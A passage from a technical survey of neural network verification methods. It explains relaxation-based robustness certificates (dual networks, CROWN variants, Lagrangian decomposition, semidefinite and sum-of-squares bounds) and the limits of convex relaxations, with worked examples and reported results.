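All other constraints have multiplier 0. In the weighted sum, s and x₁ cancel on the left-hand side, leaving x₂ + z. The right-hand side is 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5, so y ≤ 1.5 for every input.

The relaxed point x₁ = x₂ = 1, s = 0, z = 1/2 satisfies every constraint and gives y = 1.5, so no other multipliers can prove a smaller upper bound. The real network outputs 1 at these inputs. The certificate proves, for instance, that y never exceeds 1.6. This relaxation can't prove that y never exceeds 1.2, although that is also true.

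If we had used pre-activation bounds of −2 and 2, which are valid but too wide, the upper side would have been z ≤ (s + 2)/2, and the best bound would have been 2, no better than the interval bound.

### The dual as one backward pass

This linear program could go to a general-purpose solver, but it has at least one variable for every neuron, and each wrong label of each image needs its own program. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through the network produces admissible multipliers without a solver.

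Suppose the score is g(x) = cᵀz_L + d, where z_L is the output of the last hidden layer. The pass rewrites the score in terms of earlier and earlier layers. Let νᵢ be the list of coefficients on the outputs of layer i, and μᵢ the list of coefficients on its ReLU inputs. Start with ν_L = c. Each neuron then turns its entry ν into an entry μ:

| Neuron | Coefficient on its input |
|---|---|
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | μ = 0 |
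| Always active (l ≥ 0) | μ = ν |
| Unstable, ν ≥ 0 | μ = ν·u/(u − l) |
| Unstable, ν < 0 | μ = αν, for any α from 0 to 1 |

The weights carry the result back to the previous layer:

νᵢ₋₁ = Wᵢᵀμᵢ.

The two unstable cases follow from the triangle. If ν is positive, a larger z raises the score, so we replace z by its upper limit, the sloping side, which adds the constant −ν·ul/(u − l). If ν is negative, we need a lower limit on z. Both z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s hold, so z ≥ αs holds for every α between 0 and 1.

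At the input layer, only a linear function of x remains:

g(x) ≤ ν₀ᵀx + d + Σ bᵢᵀμᵢ + Σ ν·(−ul)/(u − l),

where the last sum runs over unstable neurons with positive ν. On a box around x̂, the largest value of ν₀ᵀx is ν₀ᵀx̂ + ε‖ν₀‖₁, so the final step needs no search either.

The numbers in this pass are multipliers of the linear program. Each entry of μᵢ multiplies one of the equations sᵢ = Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ. A positive ν multiplies the upper side of the neuron's triangle. When ν is negative, a fraction α of its absolute value multiplies the lower side z ≥ s, and the rest multiplies the other lower side, z ≥ 0. Every α between 0 and 1 therefore gives admissible multipliers and a valid bound.

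In the example, z has coefficient 1 in the output. The unstable case turns this into a coefficient of 1/2 on s, plus a constant of 1/2. Since s = x₁ − x₂, that adds 1/2 to the coefficient of x₁ and −1/2 to that of x₂. But x₂ also reaches the output directly with coefficient 1, so its total is 1/2. The result is

y ≤ x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

Wong and Kolter describe this recursion as a "dual network" because it closely resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Both multiply by the transposed weight matrices in reverse order. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies by 0 or 1, depending on whether the unit is active at a particular input, whereas the dual network uses slopes that are valid for every input in X.

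### Fixed slopes and optimised slopes

The slopes α did not matter for the upper bound on y, because the ReLU had a positive coefficient. They do matter for

h = x₁ − x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is never positive. The backward pass gives h ≤ (1 − α)(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − α. With α = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 1/2 it is 1/2, and with α = 0 it is 1.

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side, which is 1/2 here. The backward pass then multiplies the neuron's coefficient by the same factor whether the coefficient is positive or negative, so the pass becomes a chain of matrix products.

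CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one, chosen separately for each neuron. A common rule minimises the area between the two lines by taking α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if it is smaller. For h the two areas are equal, so the rule does not determine α, although one choice gives an exact bound and the other gives the worst possible one. The area does not depend on the score. Once the rule has fixed the slopes, nothing is left to optimise, so, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out, more running time cannot improve CROWN's bounds.

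Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) removed this restriction in *Fast and Complete*. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, starts with initial slopes, computes the bound, and adjusts the slopes by gradient descent while keeping each between 0 and 1. For h, the bound 1 − α falls as α rises, so gradient descent moves α towards 1.

For given pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can sometimes give a tighter bound than a linear program built on quickly computed pre-activation bounds. The linear program keeps those bounds fixed, but α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes used to compute them to tighten the final bound. α-CROWN still cannot beat a linear program whose pre-activation bounds are all as tight as the relaxation allows, and this limit applies to all these methods.

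Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for every neuron to measure how much the fixed slopes loosened the bounds. One of their test networks was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on attacked images. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, Wong and Kolter's slopes left 13.4% of the test images without a certificate, and the exact programs left 10.0%. The difference was smaller, 18.3% against 17.2%, for a network trained to have a good dual bound and tested with changes of up to 0.1. The exact solutions required so much computation that the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

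### Multipliers for the exact network

The Lagrangian method of Dvijotham and colleagues skips the triangle. It keeps the ReLU exact and attaches multipliers to the network's equations. In the example, μ multiplies the equation for s and λ the equation for z:

x₂ + z + μ(x₁ − x₂ − s) + λ(ReLU(s) − z).

Now let x₁, x₂, s and z vary independently within their ranges. With λ = 1, z cancels and two separate problems remain:

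[μx₁ + (1 − μ)x₂] + [ReLU(s) − μs].

For μ between 0 and 1, the part in x is at most 1 and the part in s is at most max(μ, 1 − μ), so the bound is 1 + max(μ, 1 − μ). It is 2 at μ = 0, which is the interval bound, and is lowest at μ = 1/2, where it is 1.5.

The exact ReLU gives the same answer as the triangle because, for fixed multipliers, each neuron's problem is to maximise a linear function of s and z over the ReLU's graph, and the maximum doesn't change when the graph is replaced with its convex hull, the triangle. At μ = 1/2, the part in s equals |s|/2, which is largest at s = −1 and s = 1. These correspond to the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) on the graph. Halfway between them is (0, 1/2), the relaxed point that attained 1.5 in the linear program. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that their best bound always equals that of the linear program for ReLU networks, and Salman and colleagues extended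 the result to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

This dual is easier to optimise than the dual network. Its bound is a convex function of μ and λ, which can take any values. The dual network's bound is not convex in the slopes, because slopes from different layers multiply one another, so a gradient search over the slopes can stop at suboptimal values.

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) uses fewer multipliers by making two copies of each ReLU's input. One copy must match the output of the preceding linear layer, and the other is the input to the triangle relaxation. The only multipliers are those that penalise a difference between the copies, so λ is no longer needed.

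This helps whenever λ is not optimal. With μ = 1/2 and λ = 1/2, z no longer cancels in the Lagrangian and the bound in the example rises to 2, while the decomposition gives 1.5 for the same μ. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the decomposition's bound is never looser than the Lagrangian bound with the same μ. The two bounds are equal when the multipliers are optimal, so the benefit is that the decomposition approaches the same limit faster.

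The decomposed bound is simple to evaluate because, for each unstable neuron, the algorithm compares the three corners of the triangle and keeps the best one. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, start with multipliers from a method such as CROWN and then improve them.

### Why the search can stop early

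Suppose a search in the example starts at μ = 0 and runs out of time at μ = 0.3. The bound is then 1.7, which is looser than 1.5, but the network's output still cannot exceed it. α-CROWN also gives a valid bound if it stops before its slopes are fully optimized. Unfinished pre-activation bounds are safe to use too, since a range that is too wide still contains every value the pre-activation can take.

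A solver that searches among the relaxed points instead of the multipliers may not give a valid bound if it stops early. For example, it might stop at x₁ = x₂ = 0, s = 0, z = 0.2, where the objective is 0.2, although the real network can output 1. The value at such a point is a bound only if the solver proves that no other point is better. Bunel and colleagues note that most standard linear-programming approaches therefore need to reach the optimum. The dual simplex method is an exception, but its iterations take a lot of computation and its early bounds are loose.

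### How the cost compares with a gradient pass

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the α,β-CROWN verifier, reports that one backward bound pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient pass. A complete certificate needs many such passes because it first requires pre-activation bounds, with a separate upper and lower bound for every unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter called computing these bounds the part of their method that scales worst, and considered it infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet.

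According to De Palma and colleagues, verifiers usually save computation by using a fast propagation method for the pre-activation bounds and keeping the slower optimisation for the final output. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a propagator that starts with an interval pass. It doesn't compute tighter bounds for neurons that this pass proves stable, or for the first linear layer, where intervals are already exact. A faster variant uses intervals for all the pre-activation bounds and runs only the final backward pass, which gives a looser result.

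Optimising the slopes multiplies the running time. Luna repeats the full backward pass at every step of α-CROWN, then computes a gradient through it to update the slopes. Twenty steps therefore take more than twenty times as long as the final CROWN pass alone. Graphics processors make this practical, because the work consists mostly of matrix products and many bounds can be computed in parallel. De Palma and colleagues solved several hundred linear programs at once on one processor.

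### Current tools

According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which finished first and second in the last two VNN-COMPs. In the tutorial's description, α,β-CROWN usually starts with an attack, since a counterexample would immediately disprove the guarantee. If the attack fails, it computes a bound for the whole input set. If that bound is too high, it splits the problem into cases, adding multipliers β when it splits on a neuron's state.

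The same backward pass works for functions other than ReLU, as long as each operation has linear lower and upper bounds over its input range. For example, where a sine curve is concave, the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. Li, Zhong and colleagues use this to treat a neural controller, a model of the machine it controls and a stability condition as a single function. They can then bound the whole function, including the products and trigonometric terms in the machine's equations.

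Such functions often have paths that split and rejoin, as the paths from x₂ do in the example. The coefficient of x₂ was 1/2, the sum of 1 from the direct path and −1/2 from the path through the ReLU. An implementation that continued before adding both contributions would compute the wrong bound. Luna therefore counts how many contributions each operation has yet to receive. Like other leading tools, it uses floating-point arithmetic, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

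### Input sets that are not boxes

These methods suit input sets in which each pixel varies within its own limits. They do much worse when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that X is a ball. Consider the score ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. Its true maximum is √2, or about 1.41. The triangles give

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1,

which can reach 1.71 on the disc. The constant is too large because the two triangles also have to cover the point (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

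Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the constant only needs to be as large as the maximum of (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2, which is 1 on the square around the disc but 0.71 on the disc itself. A constant of 0.71 gives a bound of 1.41, which is exact. For n inputs, the constants are n/2 for the box and √n/2 for the ball, so the box makes this part of the bound √n times too large.

An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, corrects for this by enclosing each layer's ReLU inputs in an ellipsoid as well as a box. But the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the coordinate axes, and a weight matrix usually rotates and stretches the set. If the result is a thin diagonal ellipse, any axis-aligned ellipse that encloses it is much too wide.

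In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the turned set by describing a layer's ReLU inputs as the image of the previous layer's set under the map Wx + b. For the first layer, this is exact if X is a ball or an ellipsoid. In later layers, the only new error comes from approximating the previous layer. Their method also optimises the slopes and constants of the linear bounds to fit this smaller region.

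The multipliers for the image have to satisfy a semidefinite condition on a large matrix, which is too slow to check at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace this condition with a stricter one on the sum of each row's entries. Some good multipliers fail the stricter test, but all that pass give valid bounds. The rest of the backward pass stays the same.

The table shows the share of test images with a certificate and the average time per image for two networks trained on attacked images. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. No verifier could certify a larger share than the last column shows, because attacks succeeded on the rest of the images.

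| Network and radius of the ball | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 63.5% |

The gains over SDP-CROWN were smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points, on networks whose training limited how much they stretched their inputs. The older ellipsoids were already close to the true sets on those networks. For the two networks in the table, Chiu and colleagues applied the new constraint only to the first layer.

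## Semidefinite and polynomial certificates

Semidefinite certificates improve on the triangle relaxation by relating neurons to one another through constraints that contain squares and products of the network's variables. In the earlier example y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), they reduce the upper bound from 1.5 to 1.21, while the true maximum is 1.

### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

From here on, z is the input of a ReLU and h its output. The statement h = max(0, z) is equivalent to

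h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

The equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two, so the encoding is exact. A range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. Verification then means maximising a score subject to quadratic constraints. This problem is still non-convex, but weak duality applies to it.

In the example z = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₂ + h. The following identity holds for all numbers x₁, x₂ and h:

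5/4 − y = x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂) − 2h(h − z) + (x₁ − h − 1/2)² + (y − 1)².

On any real run of the network, the first two terms are at least zero because the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The third term is zero, and squares are never negative, so y ≤ 1.25. The multipliers are 1 for each input range and −2 for the ReLU equation, and anyone can check the proof by expanding the brackets. The best multipliers lower the bound to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21, which is the smallest bound provable from these constraints.

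### The semidefinite dual

For a general network, let v be the list of all inputs and ReLU outputs, and write the constraints as qₖ(v) ≥ 0 or qₖ(v) = 0. The Lagrangian is

L(v, λ) = g(v) + Σ λₖqₖ(v),

and, as before, it is at least g on any real run when λₖ ≥ 0 for the inequalities. Since no term has a degree above two, we can collect them as

L(v, λ) = c + aᵀv + ½vᵀHv,

where c, a and H depend linearly on the multipliers. A number γ is an upper bound on the score if γ − L(v, λ) is never negative, whatever v is. This is the case exactly when the matrix

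S = [2(γ − c), −aᵀ; −a, −H]

is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. (The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.) The certificate is therefore a set of multipliers, together with γ, for which S is positive semidefinite. Any such matrix can be written as a sum of squares, which is where the two squares in the example come from. Finding the multipliers with the lowest γ is a semidefinite program.

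### Correlations between neurons

The extra tightness comes from variables for products of neuron values, which the triangle relaxation lacks. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, write the primal relaxation in terms of a matrix P. P has an entry for the product of each pair of terms in the list (1, v), including pairs of neurons in different layers. When the network runs on an actual input, P has rank one. The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that P be positive semidefinite and satisfy the network's constraints.

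The ReLU equation implies z² = h² + (h − z)², so h² ≤ z². If (x₁, x₂) lies in the disc of radius 1 from the previous section, the outputs therefore satisfy h₁² + h₂² ≤ 1, and their sum is at most √2, the true maximum. The triangles allow both outputs to be 0.85 at once, which makes their squares add up to 1.46.

The semidefinite bound on the difference between two identical units that both receive x is still 1/2, the same as the triangle bound. None of the constraints so far involves the product of the two units' outputs, so nothing forces the outputs to be equal.

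### Turning any multipliers into a bound

Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for semidefinite programs, need far too much memory for large networks. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues estimate the requirement at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). Their alternative does not require the matrix S to be positive semidefinite during the search.

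First rescale the network so that each of its N activations lies between −1 and 1, using bounds from a cheaper method. Let w = (1, v), and let M be the matrix [0, aᵀ; a, H], so that L = c + ½wᵀMw. Since w has N + 1 entries, none larger than 1 in size, its squared length is at most N + 1. For any admissible multipliers it follows that

g(v) ≤ c + ½(N + 1)·max(0, largest eigenvalue of M).

The last term, the eigenvalue correction, replaces a condition on the multipliers with a penalty added to the bound, so every step of the search gives a valid bound. The penalty can be severe for large networks. With 10,000 activations, an eigenvalue of only 0.0001 raises the bound by 0.5. The full method also has a multiplier for each entry of w, which can reduce the penalty and makes the search smoother.

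Each gradient step requires the eigenvector for the most damaging eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm approximates it using only matrix-vector products, so the matrix never has to be stored. Each product takes about as much work as a forward and backward pass through the network. An approximate eigenvalue could make the correction too small, so Dathathri and colleagues computed the final bound with a full eigendecomposition. On a large convolutional network this took 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

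They tested networks that nobody had trained to be easy to verify. The table gives the share of 500 test images with a certificate.

| Network and largest pixel change | Linear program | Semidefinite | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 activations, 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 activations, 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000 activations, 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

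The networks that Dathathri and colleagues tested in 2020 were an order of magnitude larger than any of their kind that semidefinite methods had handled. Verifying a single image could take three hours on a graphics processor. The gap between the certified results and the limit set by attacks was much wider for the largest network, and preliminary tests on even larger networks showed the same trend. On small networks, the first-order bounds were only slightly worse than the optimum found by an interior-point solver, so Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the relaxation was the main obstacle there.

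The method also handles quadratic specifications. One experiment used a decoder that turns a short code into an image of a digit. The specification limited the squared error of the image when the code changes slightly. Interval arithmetic verified half of the test cases for changes of about 0.01 standard deviations, while the semidefinite method verified half for changes of about 0.5 standard deviations.

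### Why solvers fail on deep networks

Depth is a separate problem because the solver can fail on deeper networks. Ueda and colleagues ran an established semidefinite formulation on digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer. The solver succeeded on 98% of the problems for networks with 8 layers, 14% for 10 layers and none for 12.

They trace the failures to the loss of strictly feasible points, here matrices P that satisfy the constraints and have only positive eigenvalues. Slater's condition requires such a point. Without one, finite multipliers may approach the best bound but never reach it, and the solver becomes numerically unstable. A single neuron can cause this if its upper limit is zero, which forces one diagonal entry of P, and therefore its smallest eigenvalue, to be zero. A neuron whose weights and bias are all tiny has almost the same effect.

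Removing the upper and lower limits on hidden neurons raised the success rate to 100% at 12 layers and 66% at 16, and hardly loosened the bounds on problems that every method could solve. This is in some tension with an earlier finding by Dathathri and colleagues that tighter limits on hidden neurons nearly closed the gap to attacks on several small networks. Their first-order method also needs these limits for its rescaling. Weak duality does not depend on strict feasibility, so a solver's failure makes good multipliers hard to find but does not invalidate any it has found.

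### One multiplier for a Euclidean ball

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the large matrix. It keeps the backward pass of α-CROWN and uses a semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant in each layer's linear bound, which adds one multiplier per layer.

Suppose n ReLU inputs lie in a ball of radius ρ around the origin. As in the disc example, a linear bound with slope 1/2 needs a constant that covers the sum of the terms |x|/2. For every λ > 0,

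|x|/2 ≤ λx²/2 + 1/(8λ),

because the difference between the two sides is half a square. Adding this up over the n inputs, whose squares total at most ρ², gives

Σ ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ ½Σxᵢ + λρ²/2 + n/(8λ).

Here λ is the multiplier of the ball constraint. Its best value, √n/(2ρ), makes the constant ρ√n/2, which is √n times smaller than the constant for the box. An improvement of √n is the largest possible, and the factor may be close to 1 if the layer's outputs have very unequal coefficients. The proof covers one ReLU layer and a ball centred at the origin. For balls centred elsewhere and for whole networks, the evidence is experimental.

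The largest test network had 65,000 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images. For changes with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images and α-CROWN certified 2.5%. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. The comparison favours methods that track Euclidean distances, because all the test networks had been retrained to limit how much they stretch their inputs. Simply multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors certified 47.5% of the images.

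Treating the layers separately loses some tightness. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of images at 2.5 seconds per image. A semidefinite relaxation of the whole network certified 53%, one percentage point below the attack limit, but took about 18 minutes per image. The later affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues, which also optimises the slopes, certified 44% on this network.

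### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The relaxation that failed on two identical units becomes exact with one more kind of constraint. Each ReLU has two non-negative quantities, h and h − z, and the product of any two non-negative quantities is also non-negative, even if they belong to different neurons. For the identical units,

(h₁ − h₂)² + h₁(h₂ − x) + h₂(h₁ − x) = h₁(h₁ − x) + h₂(h₂ − x) = 0.

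Both products on the left are at least zero, so the square has to be zero and the outputs are equal. The bound falls from 1/2 to 0.

A matrix P is doubly non-negative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. It is completely positive, a stricter condition, if P = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, explain that Robin Brown and colleagues had already proved that the completely positive version has no relaxation gap. That version is convex, but even deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Of its tractable relaxations, the doubly non-negative version takes the least computation.

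In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. It matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, while the ordinary semidefinite relaxation left large gaps. They then varied the width and depth, testing 100 networks of each shape, and the method found the best doubly non-negative bound in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the shape.

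To save computation, the method writes P as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This makes the search non-convex, and it searches among relaxed points, so a local optimum proves nothing. A further step has to find multipliers that confirm the optimum. When many of the non-negativity constraints hold with equality, several sets of multipliers fit the same point, and the solver may return one that does not confirm the optimum even though another would. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the set that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix.

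That search is a semidefinite program of the same size as the original. The method's favourable timings cover only the search for Y, so the method does not yet have a speed advantage in producing a certified bound. The results on random networks also do not show whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

### Sums of squares

All the multipliers so far have been numbers. A sum-of-squares certificate allows them to be polynomials in the network's variables. It is an identity of the form

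γ − g(v) = σ₀(v) + Σ σₖ(v)qₖ(v) + Σ τᵣ(v)eᵣ(v),

where the constraints are qₖ(v) ≥ 0 and eᵣ(v) = 0, each σ is a sum of squared polynomials, and each τ is any polynomial. On a real run the right-hand side cannot be negative, so g(v) ≤ γ. The identity that proved y ≤ 1.25 is a certificate of this kind with constant multipliers.

The relaxation order ω limits every term to degree 2ω. When the inputs lie in a box, the bounds approach the true maximum as ω increases, but the certificates grow quickly. A sum of squares of degree 2ω corresponds to a positive semidefinite matrix with one row for every product of at most ω variables, repeats included. For N variables, the matrix has "N + ω choose ω" rows. With 100 variables, this is 101 rows at order 1, 5,151 at order 2 and 176,851 at order 3. With 10,000 variables, it is about 50 million rows at order 2. Each inequality's multiplier has its own smaller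 matrix.

Splitting the network into blocks can keep these matrices small. In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita proved in July 2026 that the order-2 relaxation is exact for certain networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs. Each unstable neuron may share inputs with at most one other, and the shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single combined number. For every value of that number, the remaining inputs must be able to switch each neuron on or off. The score may depend on each pair's inputs only through the combinations that the two neurons use. Their earlier result covers neurons that share no inputs.

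Their worked example has four inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(u₁/2 + u₂) + 2·ReLU(u₃ − u₁/2) − ReLU(u₄) + ReLU(u₂ + 2).

The last neuron is always active and contributes u₂ + 2. The first two neurons share u₁ and form a block. Together with the term u₂, they contribute at most 9/2. The third neuron contributes at most 0. The maximum is therefore 9/2 + 2 = 6.5, while the triangle relaxation gives 7. The block has five variables after simplification, so its main matrix has only 21 rows.

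Azuma and colleagues leave open the case where a neuron shares inputs with two or more others. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron shares its inputs with all the others, so the theorem applies only if at most two neurons in the layer are unstable.

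## Why certified bounds are loose and how the looseness grows

On most of the trained networks in the previous two sections, a gap remained between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. Part of the gap comes from relaxing neurons or layers separately, which admits combinations of values that the network never produces. Applying Lagrangian duality to the exact network gives the same best bound as the relaxation, so it doesn't avoid this problem. Verification is also hard in general. Unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no short certificate of any kind.

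### Errors that build up from neuron to neuron

The earlier network y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, so its maximum output is 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 because it limits the ReLU's output using only the difference x₁ − x₂.

A constraint that includes x₂ corrects this. Let z be the ReLU's output. Since x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, both 0 and x₁ − x₂ are at most 1 − x₂, so z ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) use this example in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* to show the benefit of multi-neuron relaxations, whose constraints can each involve several neurons of a layer.

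Rewriting the network would not have removed the triangle relaxation's looseness. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that no finite ReLU network computing the maximum of two numbers gets exact bounds from this relaxation on every box of inputs. This is one form of the single-neuron barrier, the limit on all relaxations that treat each neuron separately. However, for any convex piecewise-linear function of a single input, some network does get exact bounds.

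The error also accumulates with depth. To find the maximum of many inputs, a network can compare the first two, then compare the result with the third, and so on, using one ReLU for each comparison. Suppose the relaxation allows the running maximum y to be as large as B. The next ReLU receives y − x, which ranges from −1 to B, so the triangle's upper side is

z ≤ B(y − x + 1)/(B + 1).

The new output x + z is largest at x = 1 and y = B, where it equals B + 1/(B + 1). The true maximum stays at 1, but the bound rises with every comparison:

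| Inputs | ReLU units | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.79 |
| 100 | 99 | 13.3 |

Each neuron adds less than the one before, but the total grows without limit, roughly as √(2d) for d inputs. With the joint constraint z ≤ 1 − x at each step, the bound stays at 1 for any number of inputs.

Joint constraints generally take a lot of computation. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) uses a relaxation that treats each ReLU together with all the inputs of its linear layer. In the worst case, this relaxation has one constraint for every subset of those inputs, or about 10³⁰ for a neuron with 100 inputs. One of the paper's algorithms keeps multipliers for a small set of these constraints and adds the ones that the current relaxed point violates most. Leaving out the others loosens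 the bound but keeps it valid. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reduces computation by choosing a small subset of neurons to treat jointly.

### A point that the earlier layers never produce

Even the best constraints within each layer can leave a gap. Mao and colleagues show this with a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes

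u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and its output is f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Four more ReLUs compute the absolute values, since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

The smallest possible output is 1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, they add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f = 2 − u₁ − u₂ is at least 1. If either is 0, its own term contributes 1. Suppose the specification forbids outputs below 1/2, so the score is g = 1/2 − f. The true maximum of g is −1/2, so the specification holds.

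The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Every convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. No input produces this midpoint, but a layerwise relaxation has to include it. Constraints on later layers cannot remove it, because they have to allow every point in the relaxation of the earlier layers. The best layerwise relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 on f and an upper bound of at least 1/2 on g, so it cannot prove the specification.

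The triangle relaxation also gives exactly 0 for this network, so considering the neurons of a layer jointly brings no improvement at all.

### How large the error can be

Mao and colleagues proved that for any number T, and any convex polytope of inputs larger than a single point, some ReLU network has a layerwise bound that is off by at least T.

Their construction needs only one input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The straight line between the two ends passes through (1, 1/2), which is not on this path. The output

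2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|

is 0 at (1, 1/2) but at least T everywhere on the path. This network has only five unstable neurons, so a small number of them doesn't guarantee a small gap.

The true output ranges from T to 3T and the error is always half of that range, so a large T arguably just changes the units of the output. Mao and colleagues therefore proved a second result about relative error. They start with a function that is zero at every point the first layer can reach and large elsewhere in the convex hull, and approximate it with a network. The network's real output varies by at most 1, but its layerwise bounds are at least 2T − 1 apart.

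Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove the problem unless the group includes the whole network. Suppose a relaxation can find the exact convex hull of any consecutive half of a network's layers, and layerwise relaxation fails on some six-layer network. (Mao and colleagues count linear and ReLU steps as separate layers.) Inserting eight layers in the middle that copy their input to their output gives a 14-layer network that computes the same function. No group of seven consecutive layers can include layers from both original parts, so the same error returns. The argument works for any fixed fraction below 1, and Mao and colleagues extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks.

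They call this a universal convex barrier, but the name is broader than the theorem. The completely positive program from the previous section is convex and exact for every ReLU network. It avoids the barrier because its matrix relates all neurons in all layers at once, but nobody knows how to solve it efficiently. The theorem also shows only that each relaxation gives loose bounds on some networks. Those networks include copying layers whose only purpose is to defeat the relaxation, so the theorem doesn't establish how loose the bounds are on a typical trained network.

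### Two ways to restore exact bounds

The first method adds a few neurons to the end of the network. If the output y really ranges from m to n, the function

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

leaves every real output unchanged. Call the two ReLU outputs p and q. For every y, real or relaxed, p − q lies between 0 and n − m. These limits are linear, so they also hold on the convex hull, and a layerwise relaxation now gives the exact range. The triangle relaxes p and q separately and can miss this relation.

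Adding these neurons requires knowing m and n, the values the verifier is meant to compute, so the method is not a practical algorithm, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. But it shows that every continuous piecewise-linear function has some network that a layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, which Baader and colleagues ruled out for the triangle relaxation. This is a reason to try multi-neuron relaxations in certified training.

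The other method divides the input set into convex pieces, chosen so that every layer maps each piece to a convex set. Taking convex hulls then adds no new points. In the one-input example, cutting at x = 0 leaves two straight segments, and neither contains (1, 1/2).

The number of cases needed for exact bounds depends on the relaxation. For the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues show that splitting neuron by neuron with a single-neuron relaxation takes 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, while the best layerwise relaxation needs one. A specification that leaves some room above the true maximum may need fewer cases.

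### Why the exact Lagrangian gives the same bound

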